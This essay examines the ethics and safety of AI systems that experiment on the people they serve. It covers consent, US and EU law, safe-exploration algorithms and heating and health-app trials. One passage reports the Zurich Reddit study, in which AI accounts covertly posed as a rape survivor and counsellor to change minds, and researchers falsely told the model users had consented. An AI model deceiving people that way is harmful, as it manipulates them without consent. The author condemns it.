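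The A/B argument fails here because it depends on low risk, and a cool day isn't low-risk for someone frail. The test could also mislead the system. Under the earlier response model, if the resident says and does nothing for two cool days, the system's probability that they like warmth drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, and its best setting becomes 20.1 °C. A resident who wanted 23 °C but couldn't work the dial would stay cold because of the test. The system shouldn't run it, but if the representative agrees, staff could try slightly warmer settings and watch how the resident responds.

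### Facebook and Reddit

The best-known dispute about unannounced experiments began with a paper that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from some users and some of the negative posts from others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about 0.1% fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

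The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. After a public outcry, the journal printed an expression of concern that the study might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Two of the researchers were at Cornell University, but Mollen recounts that the university's review board decided no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data itself. Mollen wants to close this gap between academic and commercial research.

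Meyer partly defends the experiment. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and earlier studies disagreed about whether friends' cheerful posts or their gloomy ones made users feel worse. Ignoring that question could have been more exploitative than investigating it. But Meyer thinks the researchers should have sought review and told the users afterwards. This seems right, and a stronger criticism is that Facebook could have invited users to join a study of their feeds, to run at an unspecified time, and still had plenty of participants.

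The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit is much harder to defend. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some comments, the AI posed as someone with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told a model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. In a draft, they reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

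The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators learned of the study only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

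None of the three views justifies the experiment, even if the researchers were right that the topic was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The A/B argument requires each version to be acceptable alone, and it isn't acceptable to invent a rape survivor to win an argument. So a study can't be excused from disclosure just because disclosure would spoil the result.

### When the experimenter is an autonomous system

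In all these cases, people decided what to test and on whom. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues considered systems that make these decisions themselves while providing a service. They argue that autonomous experiments carry their own risks, and that some common ways of reducing risk are hard to apply to them. They were especially concerned about services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. Greene, Shmueli and Ray report in *Taking the Person Seriously* that commercial platforms increasingly build these autonomous systems with reinforcement learning, which improves a system's behaviour by trial and error.

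An ethics committee normally reviews a plan that lists the treatments, participants and dates. A heating system that chooses each probe based on the response to the last one has no such list, so reviewers can approve only the rules for choosing probes, such as the permitted temperatures and the maximum number of probes. Occupants likewise can't consent to a specific test before the system has chosen it, so they have to agree to a range of possible tests.

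Bird and colleagues apply three principles from medical ethics to these systems: protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them and distributing that risk fairly. Fair distribution needs special attention when a program chooses the participants, because a method that maximises information gain will select the people it has the least data on. In a hotel these would be new guests, and in an office they might be people with unusual tastes. They could end up the coldest people in the building without anyone having intended it, and possibly without anyone noticing. The operator should therefore check how many probes each person has had, as well as the average.

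### What American law covers

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research with people, covers researchers who obtain information about a living person through an "intervention". This includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes. Having a system impose a cool day to see how the person responds fits this definition well.

But the rules apply only to research, defined as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A heating system's test of whether one occupant prefers 20 or 23 °C isn't designed to produce knowledge about people in general. The rules also cover only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, so they don't apply to most private companies, even when those companies study thousands of customers. A few states go further. Maryland, for example, requires all research on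 human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it.

If a university with a federal grant ran the same probes in 500 flats to publish findings on thermal comfort, the Common Rule would normally apply. The researchers would have to explain the study, obtain consent and let people leave without penalty. A review board could waive consent if the risk was minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm participants' rights or welfare. The researchers would still have to inform people afterwards where appropriate.

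Whether the Common Rule applies therefore depends on who funds the work and what they intend to learn. One occupant could have all these protections while another, in an equally cold room, has none. The second would still have whatever rights their tenancy and consumer law provide, but those weren't written with experiments in mind.

### What European law covers

The European Union has no general equivalent of the Common Rule for companies, but Article 5 of its AI Act has banned two relevant kinds of AI system since 2 February 2025. The first kind uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The second kind causes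 such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

An ordinary probe is unlikely to meet these conditions. Someone who feels cold and turns up the dial is making a good decision, and a chilly evening isn't normally a significant harm. Even the electricity supplier that dims a lamp to make the occupant drowsy might fall outside the ban, because missing the end of a film is hardly a significant harm either. A care home that used a resident's confusion to keep the heating down would be much more likely to break the law.

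The other part, in Articles 60 and 61, covers tests of "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale. High-risk uses include some systems for hiring or monitoring workers. Outside a supervised testing scheme, developers need an approved plan and may test for up to six months, with one possible extension. As Mollen notes, developers must generally obtain informed consent and protect vulnerable participants. Participants can leave without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Law enforcement has a limited exception to the consent requirement.

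These rules wouldn't usually apply to a thermostat learning about its owner. Most home heating systems aren't high-risk, and the rules cover tests of whether a product works and complies with the Act, not everything a finished product does to learn about a customer. The same software could therefore need written consent during an office trial but not, under this part of the Act, once it was on the market.

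Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as machinery. The ban on harmful manipulation remains in force. The testing rules are in a separate chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the original Act.

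Data-protection law covers more ordinary cases. If a company can link a temperature record to a particular occupant, the record is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The company must have a lawful reason for using the record, tell the occupant what it will be used for and collect no more data than it needs. Consent is one lawful reason, but performing a contract or pursuing a legitimate interest may also suffice. An employer can rarely rely on consent from its staff, because they may not be free to refuse. The law gives stronger protection to records that reveal illness.

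This law covers the information a probe collects, but not the cold it exposes the person to. Most of these duties therefore depend on whether the system keeps a record linked to someone, however harsh or harmless the probe is. So a probe can be lawful in both jurisdictions and still be unjustified.

### Agreeing without knowing the day

Telling someone that the room will be cool on Tuesday because the system wants to see whether they turn up the heating may change what they do. They can instead agree in advance to a range of changes over a period, without learning the day. For the flat, the agreement might cover these points:

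- between 20 and 23 °C, for up to two days in the next four weeks;
- no changes at night, when the occupant is ill or when they have visitors;
- a button that ends all probes without affecting the heating;
- an account afterwards of what the system changed and what it concluded.

American research rules already recognise something similar. Some brief and harmless studies that mislead adults are exempt from parts of the Common Rule if the participants agreed beforehand to join a study whose nature or purpose the researchers would conceal. A Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk on Meyer's research suggests that doctors tell patients nobody knows which treatment is better and ask them to help find out. That is a good model for the wording because it invites the occupant to take part and admits what the system doesn't know.

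Concealing the day of a probe works only partly, because a cold room is itself a clue. With two probes in 28 days, the chance that any given day has a probe is one in fourteen. But if the weather or the boiler causes two other cool days in that period, a cold room is due to a probe half the time. If the room is otherwise never cold, the occupant will know at once. A change of half a degree is harder to recognise than one of three degrees, though it may also be less informative. How far this awareness alters people's behaviour is open to interpretation, but evidence with this known weakness is usually better than evidence obtained by deceit.

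The system should also answer truthfully if the occupant asks whether the room is cold because of a probe. A truthful answer spoils one day's evidence at worst, and lying would deceive the person the system serves. Otherwise, the system can wait until the four weeks are over to disclose the probes, because announcing each one as it ends would help the occupant guess when the next is due. It might then tell them that the room was at 20 °C on the 14th, that they turned up the heat after an hour, and that the system now plans to hold 22.7 °C. The occupant can correct a wrong conclusion, so disclosure helps the system too.

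Meyer describes managers who refuse to tell employees about an experiment afterwards because they fear outrage. Ethics boards then block the experiment, so the managers act on instinct instead. Prior agreement should make outrage less likely, since people who expected a test have less reason to feel tricked. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends that researchers planning deceptive or sensitive tests work on platforms they control, where they can obtain consent or explain the test afterwards. An AI system in a person's home can also ask for consent first or explain a test afterwards.

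Advance consent could shrink to a line in the terms of service, like the data policy that the Facebook study relied on. A meaningful agreement states what the system may change and for how long, expires, and lets the occupant refuse without losing heating. If the occupant refuses, the system can still watch and ask questions, and the earlier calculations suggest that asking is often better anyway. Refusals also do less damage here than in an academic study, where the results may not apply to other people if only adventurous people join. A system learning one person's taste doesn't need a representative sample.

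### Shared rooms and the freedom to leave

One occupant can't consent for everyone in a room. If one person in a shared flat accepts 20 to 22 °C and the other accepts 21 to 24 °C, the system should probe only between 21 and 22 °C, even if only one of them set it up. If that range is too narrow to reveal much, the system should ask them both. Either person should be able to stop the probes, preferably without the other finding out who did, because a person may put up with a cold room to avoid an argument.

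Consent also means little if a person would lose too much by withdrawing it. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen examines live-in laboratories, homes that researchers build to test technologies on the residents. At Delft University of Technology, for example, people can live for up to two years in houses that test insulation, heating and smart-home equipment. Research codes give participants the right to withdraw without penalty, but a resident who withdraws may have to move out.

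Mollen illustrates the difference with a participant called Petra. If researchers install a device in Petra's own home and she changes her mind, they remove it and her life goes back to how it was. If they build a home around the device and she changes her mind after moving in, she has to move out. She must then find another home and pay for the move, which cost around £7,000 on average in Britain in 2020, and she may lose touch with neighbours and friends. Cheap rent makes this worse, because it attracts people who are least able to pay more elsewhere.

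Mollen counts even ordinary moving costs as a penalty if withdrawing in itself leaves the participant worse off than before they joined. Nobody has to intend the costs as a punishment, and the prospect of them puts pressure on people to stay in the research. This seems convincing when the tenancy depends on the research, but less so when a tenant could stop the research and keep the home, and only moves out for some other reason.

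If one partner wants to leave the study and the other doesn't, the couple may have to choose between living apart and both giving up their home. If one partner withdraws from the research but stays in the house, the experiment continues around that person. Children can't choose for themselves whether to stay in the study or leave.

Mollen would keep live-in laboratories, but suggests that researchers either ensure residents lose nothing by leaving the study or use only temporary residents. Ensuring this is easier with a heating system than with a laboratory, because the system can heat without probing. The operator should keep heating and probing separate, so that an occupant who withdraws from the probing keeps both the flat and the heating. A landlord who offers a discount for taking part should let tenants who withdraw keep what they have already earned, and should not set the normal rent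 so high that only participants can afford to stay.

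## Limiting discomfort and keeping the person in control

An occupant who has agreed to an occasional cool day can still suffer much more discomfort than the system estimates. In the heating example, a day at 20 °C causes 4.5 units of discomfort on average. Someone who likes a cool room has none, while someone who likes a warm room has 9, compared with 2.25 at the usual 21.5 °C. The average is too low for someone who likes a warm room because it also accounts for the possibility that the occupant likes a cool one.

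### The price of a gentler probe

The system could make a smaller change, lowering the temperature only to 20.5 °C. The warm type then has 6.25 units of discomfort and the cool type 0.25. The average is 3.25, 1.0 more than at 21.5 °C. The warm type will also be less likely to respond. Suppose it turns the heating up with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the cool type still does so with probability 0.1. An override then raises the probability that the person is the warm type to 0.86, and no override lowers it to 0.31. Expected discomfort on later days falls from 2.25 to 1.63.

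| | Probe at 20 °C | Probe at 20.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Warm type's discomfort that day | 9 | 6.25 |
| Expected discomfort added that day | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Expected saving on each later day | 1.11 | 0.62 |
| Days that must remain for it to pay | 3 | 2 |
| Net gain if 30 days remain | 31.2 | 17.5 |

The gentler probe takes less time to make up for the discomfort it causes, but it is the better of the two only if exactly two days remain. Over 30 days, it gains nearly 14 units less than the 20 °C probe. A designer who limits each occupant's discomfort to 7 units a day rules out 20 °C and gives up that extra gain.

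Repeating the gentler probe recovers most of the difference. If the occupant leaves the dial alone on the first day, the best setting falls to 20.9 °C, so a second day at 20.5 °C adds only 0.18 to the expected discomfort. A system that plans to do this can expect to gain 27.6 over the 30 days, if the occupant is equally likely to respond on each day. But a warm type who stays silent on both days experiences 12.5 units of discomfort in total, more than one day at 20 °C would have caused, so the system needs a limit on total discomfort as well as a limit on each day.

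### A limit on every trial

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting while trying only settings predicted with high confidence to be acceptable. Let $f(x)$ be the unknown value of setting $x$ to the person, and let $h$ be the lowest acceptable value. The designer supplies at least one setting known to be acceptable and a number $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance between settings. The system estimates $f$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of an untried setting from the results at similar ones and gives an uncertainty range for each prediction.

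1. For each setting, calculate a range that should contain its true value, from a lower bound $\ell(x)$ to an upper bound $u(x)$.
2. Add a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if it would be acceptable even in the worst case, judging from some setting $x$ already in the set:

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them.

3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still turn out to be the best, and those whose results could allow the set to grow.
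4. Try whichever of these has the widest range, update the model and return to step 1.

Suppose the occupant scores their comfort from 0 to 10 each evening, the lowest acceptable score is 5, and comfort changes by at most 2 points per degree. If the system is confident that 21.5 °C scores at least 7, it can try anything within one degree of it. If it then becomes confident that 20.5 °C scores at least 6, it can go down to 20 °C. If comfort falls faster than this, the system never gets to 20 °C.

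Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting the algorithm tries is acceptable, and that after a finite number of trials it can identify a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely reach. That setting may not be the best overall. If someone likes a lamp either bright or nearly off but hates everything in between, a system that starts with a bright lamp will never find the nearly-off setting.

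The researchers tested SafeOpt on existing data. One test used film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and another used the muscle responses of rats with spinal injuries to 351 electrical stimulations. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule soon did. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, the standard algorithm's fourth suggestion was a film the user had rated below the threshold. These tests support the method's logic, but no user watched a film in response to its suggestions.

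The guarantee also depends on inputs that a designer may not have. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) stresses that SafeOpt needs a correct value for $L$ and ranges that contain the true values as often as the designer specifies. The paper proposes a variant whose safety depends only on $L$. In a home, $L$ is harder to justify than the ranges. If this occupant's comfort actually changes by 4 points per degree, the first "safe" trial at 20.5 °C could score as low as 3.

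### A limit on the total

A different approach is to let individual trials go badly as long as the person doesn't lose much overall. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. One option is the default, with average reward $\mu_0$, and the system may try $K$ alternatives. If $m_s$ is the average reward of the option that the system chooses in round $s$, the constraint is

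$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \;\ge\; t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0 \quad \text{after every round } t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction the company can afford to lose. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows.

1. Calculate a range for the average reward of each option.
2. Find the option with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary bandit algorithm would.
3. Work out the budget, which is the left side of the constraint minus the right side, on the pessimistic assumption that this option and all the earlier choices are only as good as their lower bounds.
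4. If the budget would still be zero or more, choose that option. Otherwise, choose the default.

Suppose a heating system uses this rule with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a default of 21.5 °C. Until it has tried 20 °C, it must assume that setting would get the lowest possible comfort score, which is zero. Each day at 21.5 °C adds a tenth of the default's score to the budget, and a day that scored zero would use up nine-tenths of the default's score. So the system holds 21.5 °C for nine days and can try 20 °C on the tenth.

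With probability at least $1-\delta$, the constraint holds in every round, and the regret after $n$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nK\Lambda} + \frac{K\Lambda}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $\Lambda$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. The first term is what an unconstrained algorithm would lose anyway, and the second is the price of caution. It doubles if the designer halves $\alpha$, but hardly grows as the rounds go by. In a simulation with one better alternative and three worse ones, the algorithm with $\alpha = 0.1$ eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint.

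For a person, though, a limit on the total can be far too permissive. After 90 ordinary days, this rule would allow ten days in a row at the lowest possible score, and an occupant can't store warmth for later the way a company saves money. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) describes a version in which data from before deployment improve the estimates but add nothing to the budget. A home system could go further and reset its budget every week. The same paper notes that the constraint applies to average rewards, so the rewards a person actually gets can still fall below the required level by chance.

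### Where the guarantees fail with people

Both guarantees assume that each trial gives the system a reading of the true value, with errors that cancel out on average. A thermostat records overrides, which don't measure comfort. Suppose a system running SafeOpt counts the absence of an override as a good score, and the occupant can't work the dial. When no override comes at 20.5 °C, the algorithm would judge 20 °C safe, and then 19.5 °C after none comes at 20 °C. It would keep lowering the temperature in small steps, judging each one safe. This is probably the most dangerous failure, because it affects the people who are least able to object.

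They also assume that the value of a setting stays fixed while the system learns. Sui and colleagues deliberately exclude decisions that change the conditions for later ones, but an occupant who slept badly in a cold room may find the next evening's temperature harder to bear. Wu and colleagues do give a version in which the alternatives' rewards can change in any way, but the reward lost to caution then grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, and the default's reward must still be fixed.

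Even a small probability of failure in each home can mean many failures overall. With $\delta = 0.01$, a company that installs the system in 10,000 flats could expect the limit to fail in up to 100 of them. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a chilly evening, but not if someone could get hypothermia.

### How health apps experiment within limits

Some health apps already use algorithms to vary the messages they send to people who have agreed to take part. A bad choice is usually just annoying, because the apps don't change anyone's surroundings. But their designers still had to decide how much freedom to give the algorithm and what should happen when it breaks.

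HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, began with a 42-day trial of 37 inactive adults. Five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send an activity suggestion, for a total of 7,770 possible occasions. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) puts the probability of sending one at 0.6, while *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) puts it at 0.30, perhaps because they count different kinds of suggestion. The app sent nothing if its sensors showed that the person was already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*.

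The researchers used these data to design a learning algorithm for a second version, aimed at people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a first week in which participants only wore an activity tracker. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which analyses 91 users, reports that the app then sent messages with fixed probabilities for a week before the algorithm took over. Even then, the algorithm could not send a message when doing so would be unethical or infeasible. A heating system could likewise watch for a week, then make small scheduled changes for a week, before it chooses any probe itself.

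These algorithms usually can't become certain about what to send. If the algorithm wants to send a message with probability $\hat\pi$, the software uses

$$\pi = \min\{\pi_{\max},\, \max(\hat\pi,\, \pi_{\min})\}.$$

In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), the scientific team chooses the limits on the probability of sending a message, which were 0.1 and 0.9 in its simulations. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024), which describes an app for young adults who use cannabis, keeps this probability between 0.2 and 0.8 with a smooth curve instead of a cut-off. With two decisions a day for 30 days, a MiWaves participant could expect between 12 and 48 messages, whatever the algorithm had learned. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) still uses limits of this kind.

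These limits are mainly meant to keep the data useful for analysis after the trial. The upper limit also stops the algorithm from messaging people constantly, but the lower one makes it send some messages that it predicts will do no good. This is reasonable in a trial, where the results will help other patients. A heating system that serves one occupant should have a maximum rate of probing but no minimum, because there is no reason to make the room cold once the system has learned enough about the occupant's preferences.

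### What happened in the Oralytics trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush. From September 2023 to July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles each used it for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time, with a probability that depended on the estimated chance that the prompt would help. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using all patients' pooled data. A fault corrupted seven patients' data, so the researchers analysed only the other 72.

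To check whether the algorithm's apparent learning was real, the researchers picked 16 situations and, for each, simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that situation. If the real algorithm's estimates looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance. The algorithm had learned that a prompt helped in the evening when someone had been brushing for about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt didn't help in the morning when someone brushed for about 100 seconds and was using the app. In a third situation, a morning with poor brushing and more frequent prompts, its growing confidence was probably due to chance. A home system could also become confident by chance, so its confidence alone shouldn't justify a stronger probe.

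Pooling the patients' data also reduces how much the algorithm has to learn from each of them. In simulations based on the trial, pooling raised average brushing quality only from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds. Trella and colleagues leave the trial's main health result to a separate analysis. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of a registry entry, lists a follow-up trial that compares people with and without the coaching. The follow-up is due to enrol 230 people and finish in September 2027.

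The trial is more informative about breakdowns. Every morning, the system made a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days and stored it on their phone. If the phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one. If the system couldn't make a schedule from its estimates, it decided whether to send each prompt with the equivalent of a coin toss. It kept damaged data but didn't learn from them. The trial needed all three fallbacks. The algorithm's server failed twice, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second, and they continued to get prompts from their stored schedules.

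*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the Oralytics trial with the MiWaves trial, which had 122 participants. It sorts problems by severity. A red problem, such as sending far too many prompts, harms someone's experience or makes the data useless. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and a green problem only needs to be recorded so that later analysis can account for it. Oralytics staff checked by hand for excessive prompts and for probabilities outside the limits, while the MiWaves software checked for them automatically. Neither problem occurred in either trial.

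The failures were more mundane. In Oralytics, staff noticed that very few people had prompts scheduled. A program hadn't waited long enough to collect the schedules. On the first day of MiWaves, researchers removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records weren't updated, so one person got a decision meant for another. Low memory later crashed the system twice. A thermostat is at least as likely to fail like this as to learn something dangerous. If its server goes down on a cool day, the room could stay at 20 °C for a week. The thermostat should therefore return to the ordinary temperature, because choosing between settings at random would continue the experiment unsupervised.

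### Limits that no information can buy

Some changes should be off the list before the system starts comparing them. The system then solves

$$\max_{a \in A_{\text{allowed}}} \left[\text{VoI}(a) - \text{cost}(a)\right],$$

where $A_{\text{allowed}}$ contains only the changes that the designer and the occupant permit. A large penalty for dangerous changes wouldn't do the same job, since a long tenancy could outweigh it. The boiler or lamp should also enforce the limits itself, so that a mistake in the learning software can't remove them.

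The World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) proposes 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population during cold seasons in temperate or colder climates. It strongly recommends that homes be warm enough to protect residents' health. For heat, WHO's review used a cut-off of 24 °C, based on an earlier finding of "no demonstrable risk" to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C. The 20 °C probe is inside that range, but the finding covers only healthy people. Ade (2022) reports in *How Cold Is Too Cold?* that WHO's 1987 advice was 20 to 21 °C for rooms used by older people, so even the gentler probe would leave little margin there.

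Ade also criticises the 18 °C figure. Researchers reviewing the subject couldn't find the evidence behind the original recommendation, and more recent studies gave them only moderate certainty that warming a cold house reduces health risks. This is a good reason to doubt that 18 °C is exactly right, but a heating system shouldn't look for a better number by experiment, because a thermostat can't measure what the cold does to someone's blood pressure or lungs. The system should stay further from the limit when the limit is uncertain.

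A system most clearly needs hard limits where the person can't use the override in time. Someone who can't see a step may fall before they reach the switch, so the system shouldn't test how little light they'll accept on the stairs. Flashing light can trigger a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy, who may not know they have the condition, so the system shouldn't use visible flicker as a probe either. A sleeping person can't object to a change without waking up, and their silence is poor evidence of what they prefer, so probing at night risks their sleep and may teach the system nothing.

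### Overriding, returning and stopping

Within these limits, the occupant's best protection is a dial that works at once. It should work without an internet connection, a password or a reason, and the system should then leave the new setting alone instead of drifting back to 20 °C an hour later. (The system must also have nothing to gain from making the dial harder to use, which is a problem of incentives.)

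The earlier calculations charged a full day of discomfort for each probe, so an override makes the probe less harmful than they suggest. If a warm type turns the dial after two hours and the room returns to 21.5 °C straight away, their discomfort for the day is

$$\frac{2 \times 9 + 22 \times 2.25}{24} \approx 2.8,$$

down from 9. But in the response model, one warm type in five does nothing, and the dial doesn't help them. An automatic return does. If the probe ends by itself after four hours, a silent warm type has about 3.4 units of discomfort. The shorter probe also gives people less time to notice and respond, so its evidence is weaker, but it protects exactly those whom the override misses.

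The Oralytics phones suggest how to make that return reliable. The thermostat should store the ordinary schedule itself and treat each probe as an exception with an expiry time. The old setting should then come back without a new command, even if the thermostat has lost contact with the learning software.

The occupant should be able to open the record of probes at any time, even if the system doesn't otherwise show it until the agreed period ends. The record should also include faults. If the boiler failed on the day of a probe, an occupant who turned up the dial was responding to the fault, and the system shouldn't count that as a preference for 23 °C.

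Two statistical stopping rules are not enough to protect the occupant. SafeOpt can stop when none of the settings still worth trying has a range wider than $\varepsilon$, and a system that calculates the value of information can stop when another probe would add more expected discomfort than it saves. Suppose the occupant turned the heating up during the first day at 20 °C, which raised the probability of the warm type to 0.89. A second day at 20 °C would add 7.1 to the expected discomfort and save 0.21 on each later day. If at least 34 later days remained, a system using the second rule would repeat the probe, even though the occupant has already rejected that temperature.

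So if the occupant overrides a probe, the system should not repeat it for the rest of the agreed period, even if its calculation favours doing so. The system should also stop probing after a fixed number of days or a fixed total of discomfort, and whenever the occupant is ill or asks it to stop. An occupant who doesn't object may never have found the dial, so before the system settles on a cooler temperature, it should ask whether they are comfortable and show them how to turn the heating up.

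## Trials with heating and lighting

Engineers have tested several systems that learn what temperature or light a person likes, some in occupied offices and some only on simulated people. Conventional controls hold a fixed temperature or use a formula such as the *predicted mean vote*, which estimates how a large group would rate a room on a seven-point scale from cold to hot, so they don't learn about individuals. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's preferred temperatures may differ by as much as 3 °C, which is the gap between the warm type and the cool type in the heating example.

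Trials in real buildings are rare. Of 2,892 papers on two advanced ways of controlling heating and cooling, only 4% focused on field demonstrations. One reason, according to MIT's *A Simpler Path to Occupant-Centric Control in Existing Buildings* (2026), is that controls that respond to occupants often need sensors and computing that are impractical to add to an existing building.

### A preference with a single peak

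Awalgaonkar and colleagues assume that how much a person likes each temperature $x$ follows a curve $u(x)$ that rises to one peak and then falls. If someone in a room at 21 °C wants it warmer, their peak must be above 21 °C, so the system has little reason to try anything cooler. The system learns the rest of the curve in three steps.

1. Hold the room at one temperature for 30 minutes, then ask whether the occupant is satisfied or would prefer it warmer or cooler.
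2. Use the answer to update the belief about the curve.
3. Move to the temperature with the highest expected improvement, and return to step 1.

A query here includes changing the temperature, and the occupant answers after half an hour in the room, so they don't have to predict what they would like. The researchers considered asking people to compare two temperatures, but decided against it because the room changed so slowly that people would probably have forgotten the first.

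The response model treats each answer as evidence about the slope of the curve:

$$P(y \mid u, x) \propto \Phi\big(y\,u'(x)\big).$$

Here $y$ is 1 for "warmer", −1 for "cooler" and 0 for "satisfied". $u'(x)$ is the slope at the current temperature, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Where the curve climbs steeply, "warmer" is likely and "cooler" is unlikely. At the peak, all three answers are equally likely.

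Oddly, the formula taken literally lets the system learn only from occupants who want a change. For a satisfied occupant, $y$ is 0, and $\Phi(0)$ is one half whatever the slope. The formula then gives "satisfied" a probability of one third at every temperature, so that answer doesn't change the belief.

To choose the next temperature, the system calculates

$$\text{EUI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{u(x) - \hat u_{\text{best}},\, 0\}\right],$$

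where $\hat u_{\text{best}}$ is the highest estimated value among the temperatures it has already tried. Unlike information gain, this favours temperatures that the person might like better than any so far. But it counts every disappointment as zero, however unpleasant. Suppose one temperature is equally likely to be 1 point better or 1 point worse than the current best, and another is equally likely to be 2 points better or 10 points worse. The expected improvement is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the system tries the second. A home system would need a separate limit on discomfort, such as those in the safe exploration algorithms.

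### Six people in three offices

The trial, which an ethics board had approved, ran for 23 days in October 2018 in three private offices in West Lafayette, Indiana. Six people aged 20 to 35 worked there from nine to four in their usual clothes. The system could set any temperature from 20 to 28 °C in half-degree steps, changing it by at most 3 °C at a time, and the participants couldn't override it. They clearly knew that the temperature would keep changing, because some used the comment box to ask the system to keep it as it was. At 24 °C, one wrote, "I would prefer these conditions".

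For four people, the system's estimates of their ideal temperatures settled between 22.5 and 24 °C after five to eight questions. The other two people showed no clear peak in preference after ten questions. One's ideal temperature was probably between 20.2 and 23.4 °C, and the other's between 22.8 and 26.8 °C. Even for the first four, the range that contained the ideal with 95% probability was wider than the researchers' original target of 1 °C.

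The two people without a peak had said they were satisfied at temperatures at least two degrees apart. They resemble the occupant in the earlier example who only dislikes a cool room, a preference that the single-peak assumption rules out. Awalgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the assumption. The difference matters in practice because a heating system can save energy if someone is happy anywhere between 21 and 23 °C, but not if their preference peaks sharply at 23 °C.

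People's answers also weren't entirely consistent. One participant was satisfied at 22 °C on arrival but later wanted a room at 22.5 °C to be warmer. Another asked for more warmth at 23.5 °C while commenting that they liked the temperature.

It is hard to tell how much the method's choice of temperatures helped. With three simulated occupants, it found the preferred temperature in five or six questions, fewer than random choice needed, but random choice is easy to beat. Each answer shows whether to go warmer or cooler, so a rule that always tried the middle of the remaining range would need at most five questions to search the 17 permitted temperatures, as long as the answers were right. A Bayesian method should cope better with wrong answers, but the six real people tried only that method. The trial also ended once the system had an estimate, so it doesn't show whether people still liked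 that temperature a week later.

Still, five to ten questions is few. Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite a study by Daum and coauthors in which it took more than 90 votes to settle a person's profile. But that profile described how the person felt across a range of temperatures, which is harder to learn than one temperature they like.

### Choosing which answers to collect

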